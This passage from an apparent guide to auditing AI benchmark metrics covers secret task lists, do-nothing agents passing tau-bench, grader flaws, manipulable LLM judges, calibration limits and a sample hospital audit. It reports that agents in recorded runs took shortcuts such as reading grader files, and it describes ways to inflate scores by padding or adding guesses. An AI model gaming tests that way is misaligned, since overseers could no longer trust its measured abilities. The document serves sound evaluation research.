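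### Keeping the tasks secret

Weights can't help with a task that isn't on the benchmark. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, study an evaluator who knows only some of the tasks that matter and a developer who may know more. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list, the developer's best response is to improve on those tasks and ignore all others. They prove that no fixed, published selection can guarantee the best result for society when the evaluator's list is incomplete.

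Their alternative is to keep the list of tasks private, draw one at random and use the result on that task as the score. The developer then does best by maximising its average performance over all the tasks that might be drawn, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. If those beliefs match the tasks' real importance, the developer's best response is also the best one for society. The method can improve performance on tasks the evaluator has never thought of, provided the developer believes they might be on the list.

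This result depends on secrecy. If the developer knows the list, a random draw from it has the same expected score as the average over the whole list, so the developer's best response doesn't change. A random draw also doesn't stop a developer from trading safety for easy gains. If one question is drawn at random from the 100 in the earlier example, the new version still has the higher expected score, 76% to 73%.

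Scoring a single task is also very noisy. Using $k$ tasks divides the variance by about $k$, but it shows the developer more of the list each time. After $t$ rounds the developer has seen $kt$ tasks, and Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most a fixed maximum multiplied by

$$\frac{kt}{kt+F},$$

where $F$ is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 such tasks, 40 rounds of one task each give a limit of 9% of the maximum. With ten tasks per round, the limit is 50%.

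Evaluators can counter the leak by finding gaps in their list and adding tasks to fill them. Truong and colleagues simulated this with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The tasks drew on eight underlying skills, and the evaluator knew only four of them at the start. Without corrections, the loss grew over time, and faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round, but with corrections it rose at first and then shrank. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated the list slowly, as many public benchmarks do. Because the developers were simulated, the experiment tests the theory's logic more than its realism.

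When a benchmark's tasks are private, outsiders can't check them for wrong answer keys or unfair questions, but the scoring rule can stay public. In Truong and colleagues' model, the evaluator announces the formula and the sampling method and withholds only the tasks, so anyone can still derive the best response.

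## Testing a metric on real systems and judging whether a failure matters

An auditor can work out from a metric's formula which response would score highest. Running the metric on actual outputs checks that result and also exposes faults in the tasks, the grading software or the judge.

### Trivial systems

The easiest experiment is to submit systems that do no useful work: one that always gives the same answer, one that answers at random, one that abstains or returns nothing, and one that lists every possible answer.

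*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that does nothing on the airline tasks of τ-bench. It scored 38%, ahead of a GPT-4o agent at 35%, because 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes them by leaving the booking database unchanged. Printing the whole database in the reply adds another 2 points, because a few tasks only check whether the reply contains certain text.

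Using pass^k, which requires all $k$ attempts at a task to succeed, makes this fault worse. The idle agent passes the same tasks every time, so its score stays at 38% however large $k$ is, while a real agent's score falls. The retail half of the benchmark is less affected. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run passes 5 of its 115 tasks.

Constant answers can also beat real models on safety benchmarks. R-Judge asks a model to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe, and scores the labels by F1. If a share $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of $\pi$, so its F1 is

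$$\frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

In R-Judge, $\pi$ is 52.7%, which gives 0.690. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models. Five scored below 0.690, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

F1 also fails to separate two models above the line. o3-mini correctly passed 97% of the safe records and had an F1 of 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B passed only 4% of them, yet its published figures also imply an F1 of about 0.70. Balanced accuracy separates them clearly, at 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B.

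### Damaged and padded outputs

Trivial systems test only the bottom of the scale. To test the rest, an auditor can edit a real system's outputs and check whether the score changes as it should. The score should fall if an edit removes or corrupts information, and it shouldn't rise if an edit only adds length, polish or confidence.

For agents, the auditor can test the grading software by replaying a recorded run through it, without calling a model. τ-bench's grader passes this test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that a successful run scored 1, and that corrupting a single database write reduced the score to 0.

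An early version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit flaws in websites, failed the padding test. One kind of attack makes a database pause by running a SLEEP command. The grader counted the attack as successful if the command appeared anywhere in the database's log, even if it never ran, so an agent could pass by including the command in any query. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this error inflated performance by 32.5%.

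### Metrics for free text

Reviews, summaries and long answers are harder to grade, and researchers usually validate a metric for them by checking that it correlates with human ratings. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) also require that the score fall when a text loses information and not rise when someone manipulates the text without adding information.

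They applied these principles to metrics that compare a text with a reference text for the same task. Their seven datasets cover peer review (three), summarisation (two) and question answering (two), and four of the seven have human ratings they could correlate with the scores. The degradations were:

- deleting every other sentence
- deleting every other sentence and having a language model fill the gaps
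- compressing the text to about a tenth of its length
- reversing its verdict
- swapping in a text from another task
- rewriting it from weak context, such as the opening of a news story

Each manipulation added the same empty sentences to every text, rephrased the texts, or made their opinions more positive, negative, neutral or extreme. Because not every change suits every dataset, there were 37 degradation tests and 30 manipulation tests. A metric fails a degradation test if its average score doesn't fall significantly, and fails a manipulation test if its average score rises significantly.

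| Metric | Average correlation with human ratings | Degradation tests failed, of 37 | Manipulation tests failed, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.48 | 5 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.47 | 4 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.44 | 5 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.42 | 10 | 26 |
| GEM | 0.30 | 5 | 7 |
| Statement-level metric | 0.28 | 3 | 0 |
| TVD-MI | 0.14 | 15 | 0 |

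The four judges agree best with people and are by far the easiest to manipulate. Agreement with human ratings therefore doesn't imply resistance to manipulation. This makes sense, because the correlation comes from ordinary texts that nobody had altered to raise the score. (Three older metrics, ROUGE-L, BLEU and BERTScore, compare wording or word meanings. They averaged about 0.05, and each had a negative correlation on at least one dataset.)

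The last three metrics in the table estimate mutual information, which is how much one text reveals about another. GEM measures how much easier the reference becomes for a language model to predict once the model has read the candidate text. TVD-MI asks a model whether the two texts describe the same item, then subtracts its answer for an unrelated reference. The statement-level metric, which is new, splits each reference into single claims and asks a model which of them the candidate supports:

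$$\text{score}=\text{share of own reference's claims supported}-\text{share of unrelated references' claims supported}.$$

This is the Peirce score's hit rate minus false alarm rate in another form. Vague text that seems to support everything scores 0.

These metrics rely on a theorem that rewriting a text without seeing the reference can't increase the mutual information between the two. The computed score is only an estimate, so if its average error is never more than $\varepsilon$, a rewrite can raise the expected score by at most $2\varepsilon$. But $\varepsilon$ may not be small for strange texts, so the experiment was necessary. The statement-level metric used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check the claims, and the same model failed 20 manipulation tests when used as a direct judge, so the metric's robustness seems to come from the formula rather than from a better model.

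A metric can also pass the manipulation tests by being insensitive. Random scores would fail only one or two of those 30 tests, but about 35 of the 37 degradation tests. This makes TVD-MI's lack of failures on the manipulation tests less impressive. The statement-level metric failed only 3 degradation tests, so insensitivity can't explain its manipulation result.

Some of the 83 failures counted against the judges may not be real failures. Rephrasing accounts for 22 of them, and a clearer version of the same review may be worth more to a reader. The empty sentences are a cleaner test, and they account for only 7, all in peer review. A similar doubt applies to the rewrites from weak context, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.18 standard deviations above the originals for medical questions. Xu and colleagues count this as rewarding shallow text, but Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote these rewrites, and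 its new answer to a question may be better than the original. Anyone repeating the experiment should collect human ratings of the altered texts to settle whether they deserved their higher scores.

The alterations were also fixed in advance, whereas a system trained on a metric would search for new ones. Under the statement-level formula, it might learn to add guesses. Suppose a reference contains ten claims and an answer supports six of them and no unrelated ones, for a score of 0.6. If the answer adds ten plausible guesses and two of them match other claims in the reference, the score rises to 0.8. The eight wrong guesses do not lower the score unless they contradict a claim in the reference. None of the six manipulations tests for this fault, which could be serious in medical answers.

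### Simulated systems and noise

Simulations let an auditor count misrankings, because the true order is known. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026) did this in three simple environments. It made 20 versions of an expert agent by replacing more and more of its actions with random ones, which gives 190 pairs per environment. Success rate ordered no pairs correctly in two of the environments and 38% in the third, probably because most versions still finished the task and tied. Success weighted by path length, which also penalises detours, ordered 92% of pairs correctly on average, though the difference was statistically clear for only 48%. Running more episodes would help make those differences clear, but it would not help with the ties in success rate.

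That is the practical distinction between a metric failure and noise: noise shrinks as the test gets longer. Suppose one model answers 45% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the rest, while another gets 40% right and 10% wrong and abstains on the other 50%. Under a directive to answer only when at least 75% sure, the second model is far better. For comparison, take two models that never answer wrongly, one with 45% correct and the other with 40%. If the metric is accuracy, the chance of ranking the worse model first is roughly:

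| Questions | Guesser against cautious model | Two models that never answer wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1% |

The same evaluation can contain both errors that a larger sample will fix and errors that it won't. *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (2026) considers models that predict how people will behave, scored on whether their top prediction matches one person's choice. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B. If the sampled person chose B, a model that reports exactly these shares scores lower than one that always predicts B. A larger sample will correct that ranking, but the model that reports the exact shares will still tie with one that predicts A with certainty, because both have A as their top prediction.

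A simulation can only reveal the faults that its designer allows for. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) simulates models that break a rule at known rates between 1% and 50%, and judges with known error rates that are the same for every model. If a judge flags violations more often than acceptable responses, the model that breaks the rule more often will also have the higher measured rate on average, so any misranking comes from sampling noise. Real judges' error rates can differ between models, as in the earlier example of two equally safe systems with measured attack success rates of 46% and 60%. An auditor who wants to test for this has to simulate judges whose error rates vary by model.

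The protocol used to run a benchmark can reverse a ranking too. *Measured or Real?* (2026) simulates benchmarks with six models, 2,365 questions and two protocols. When the true order of two models differed between protocols, pooling the results still produced a single stable winner for 64.6% of pairs. A procedure that examined the protocols separately never made this error, and it correctly detected the dependence on protocol for 68.3% of pairs. However, it was less sensitive than pooling. When two models were nearly tied but had the same order under both protocols, it identified the better one in 4.5% of pairs, compared with 33.3% for pooling.

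Small sets of models can mislead in the same way as small sets of questions. Wang and colleagues first compared seven models and found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. Among randomly chosen groups of seven models, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

### How finely a benchmark can measure calibration

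Calibration error usually needs more data than accuracy does. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, derives a floor below which a passive test can't reliably measure it:

$$\delta=\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, $\varepsilon$ is the model's error rate, and $L$ limits how quickly the gap between accuracy and confidence can change as confidence changes. The cube root comes from choosing the number of bins, $B$, to balance two errors. Wide bins cause an error of up to $L/B$, and narrow ones cause noise of about $\sqrt{\varepsilon B/n}$. The two are equal when $B=(L^2n/\varepsilon)^{1/3}$, where both equal $\delta$. Halving the floor takes eight times as many questions, compared with four times for accuracy.

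For MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, the paper reports that differences in calibration error below about 0.028 can't be verified, compared with 0.006 for accuracy. (But the formula gives 0.025 with the stated values, $L=1.4$ and $\varepsilon=0.16$, and so does one of the paper's tables.) For TruthfulQA, which has only 817 questions, the limit for calibration error is between 0.093 and 0.139.

The result depends on several assumptions:

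- The gap changes smoothly with confidence, at a rate of at most $L$. The estimate of $L$ for one model was 1.41, with an interval from 1.13 to 3.02.
- The answers are independent, and the model's confidences are concentrated near its accuracy.
- The auditor uses a fixed set of questions instead of choosing them according to the model's confidence.
- The floor covers the worst possible pattern of miscalibration. The theorem gives only its order of magnitude, and the figures set the unknown constant to 1.

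The worst case, a model that is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others, didn't occur among the models in the paper. Llama-3.1-405B had an average confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 84%, and its calibration error of 0.118 is essentially the difference between the two. A test can measure such a gap about as precisely as it can measure accuracy. The 95% interval for Llama's calibration error is 0.113 to 0.124, and the one for Qwen3-Next-80B is 0.137 to 0.149. The intervals don't overlap, but the two errors differ by only 0.025, so a rule that treats every difference below 0.028 as a tie would discard a clear result.

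The accuracy floor of 0.006 is also approximate, because it is two standard errors of a single model's accuracy. For the difference between two models' accuracies, two standard errors is about 0.009 if their errors are independent, and about 0.005 if exactly one of the models is right on 10% of the questions.

Wang goes too far by applying the calibration floor to differences in accuracy, and so claims that the rankings in 65% of MMLU's subjects are pure noise. In professional law, for example, the best and worst of three models had accuracies of 72% and 68% on 1,534 questions. Wang treats this gap as noise because it is smaller than the calibration floor of 17.5 points, but the usual threshold for a difference in accuracy would be about 3.3 points.

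The floor is still a useful warning for small benchmarks, especially when models err in both directions. Before announcing that calibration has improved, an evaluator should calculate an interval for the difference by resampling the questions. Choosing questions by the model's stated confidence also reduces the error, in theory to about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/n}$, which no longer depends on $L$. In the MMLU experiment, 2,000 questions chosen this way left errors of only 0.008 to 0.009.

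### Whether a failure matters

Almost every metric fails some test, so an auditor has to decide which failures to fix first. Four considerations seem most useful, and earlier cases illustrate both ends of each:

| | Less serious | More serious |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the best response from the directive | On 500 questions, the Brier Index favours reporting 70.04% instead of 70% | A model with an F-score of 0.40 does best by answering at 20% confidence |
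| Cost of reaching it | Waiting for fifty tails in a row to exploit a sequential calibration measure | Adding "always give your best guess" to the instructions |
| Optimisation | A single private test of finished models | A public leaderboard or a training reward |
| Effect on a decision | The same system wins under every reasonable penalty | Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon change places as the penalty rises |

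An auditor can best measure the distance between the behaviour a metric rewards and the directive by the harm the directive is meant to prevent. Moving a threshold from 80% to 50% is harmless if a model has no answers in that range. To estimate how hard the metric is to exploit, the auditor can try the exploit, for instance by adding one sentence to a model's instructions and scoring the model again. To find out whether the failure affects a decision, the auditor can rank the systems again under a metric that is consistent with the directive and see whether the choice changes.

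If the distance is tiny or the decision stays the same, that is usually enough reason to leave a metric unchanged. A lack of optimisation is not enough reason, because a metric can misrank systems that nobody has tuned to it.

R-Judge is a good answer to the objection that models don't try to maximise evaluation scores. Llama-3.1-8B called nearly everything unsafe, and as far as anyone knows, no developer trained it to do that to raise its F1. It still got about the same F1 as o3-mini, so a buyer who trusted that score would have considered the two models equal.

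The objection is also becoming less true of agents. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,385 recorded runs on 15 benchmarks for shortcuts such as finding published solutions or reading the grader's files. It found evidence of shortcuts in 67% of the runs on one benchmark and 67% of the tasks on another. In paired comparisons, they raised scores by 0.45 to 1.00. This doesn't show that agents work out the best response to a scoring formula, and most of the faults they exploited are in the test environment rather than the metric. But an auditor can no longer assume that a loophole is safe because only a deliberate cheat would use it.

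Another objection is that a metric can be somewhat improper if it gives people a simple number. People understand "76% correct" immediately, and a score that nobody understands won't guide anyone's decisions. This is a reasonable defence of the Brier Index on a long test, but a weaker one for F1 or the hallucination rate, since neither is simpler than the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Changing a metric breaks comparisons with older results, but a leaderboard can publish both versions for a while.

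### A model audit record

Suppose a hospital group is choosing a chatbot to answer staff questions about drug doses. The group uses an invented metric called DoseScore, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Any answer, right or wrong, also gets a bonus of up to 0.2 for the quality of its explanation, which a language model rates from 0 to 1. The final score is the total divided by the number of questions, times 100. The group's directive is "answer only if at least 80% sure".

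If the explanation's rating is $q$, an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p+0.2q$. That is better than abstaining whenever

$$p>0.5-0.2q.$$

With a typical rating of 0.5, the threshold is 40%. Suppose a model's confidence is accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The last column shows a replacement that gives 1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention.

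| Strategy | Wrong answers per 100 questions | DoseScore | Replacement, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Answer above 80% | 2 | 60 | 10 |
| Answer above 40% | 18 | 68 | −30 |
| Answer everything | 50 | 60 | −150 |

A chatbot that answers everything gets the same DoseScore as one that follows the directive, with 25 times as many wrong doses. The completed record might look like this, with invented results for the padding test:

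| Entry | Finding |
|---|---|
| Formula | 100 × (correct + 0.5 × abstentions + 0.2 × sum of explanation ratings) / questions |
| Directive | Answer only if at least 80% sure |
| Best response | Answer above 40% confidence and make the explanation look as good as possible |
| Trivial systems | Fail: answering everything ties with following the directive |
| Correcting one error | Pass: the score rises if the explanation's rating stays the same |
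| Corrupting correct doses | Pass: the score falls by 1 point for each one in 100 |
| Padding explanations | Fail: three empty sentences raise the average rating from 0.50 to 0.75, which lowers the answering threshold to 35% |
| Known-truth simulation | Fail: the model that answers above 40% beats the one that follows the directive in about 96% of 50-question tests and nearly all 500-question tests, so this isn't noise |
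| Severity | High: 16 extra wrong answers per 100 questions, one added instruction needed, suppliers tune to the score, and the hospital buys the winner |
| Recommended change | Use the replacement score, publish explanation ratings separately, and print the counts of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions |
| Repeat the audit | Whenever the formula, the judge or its instructions change |
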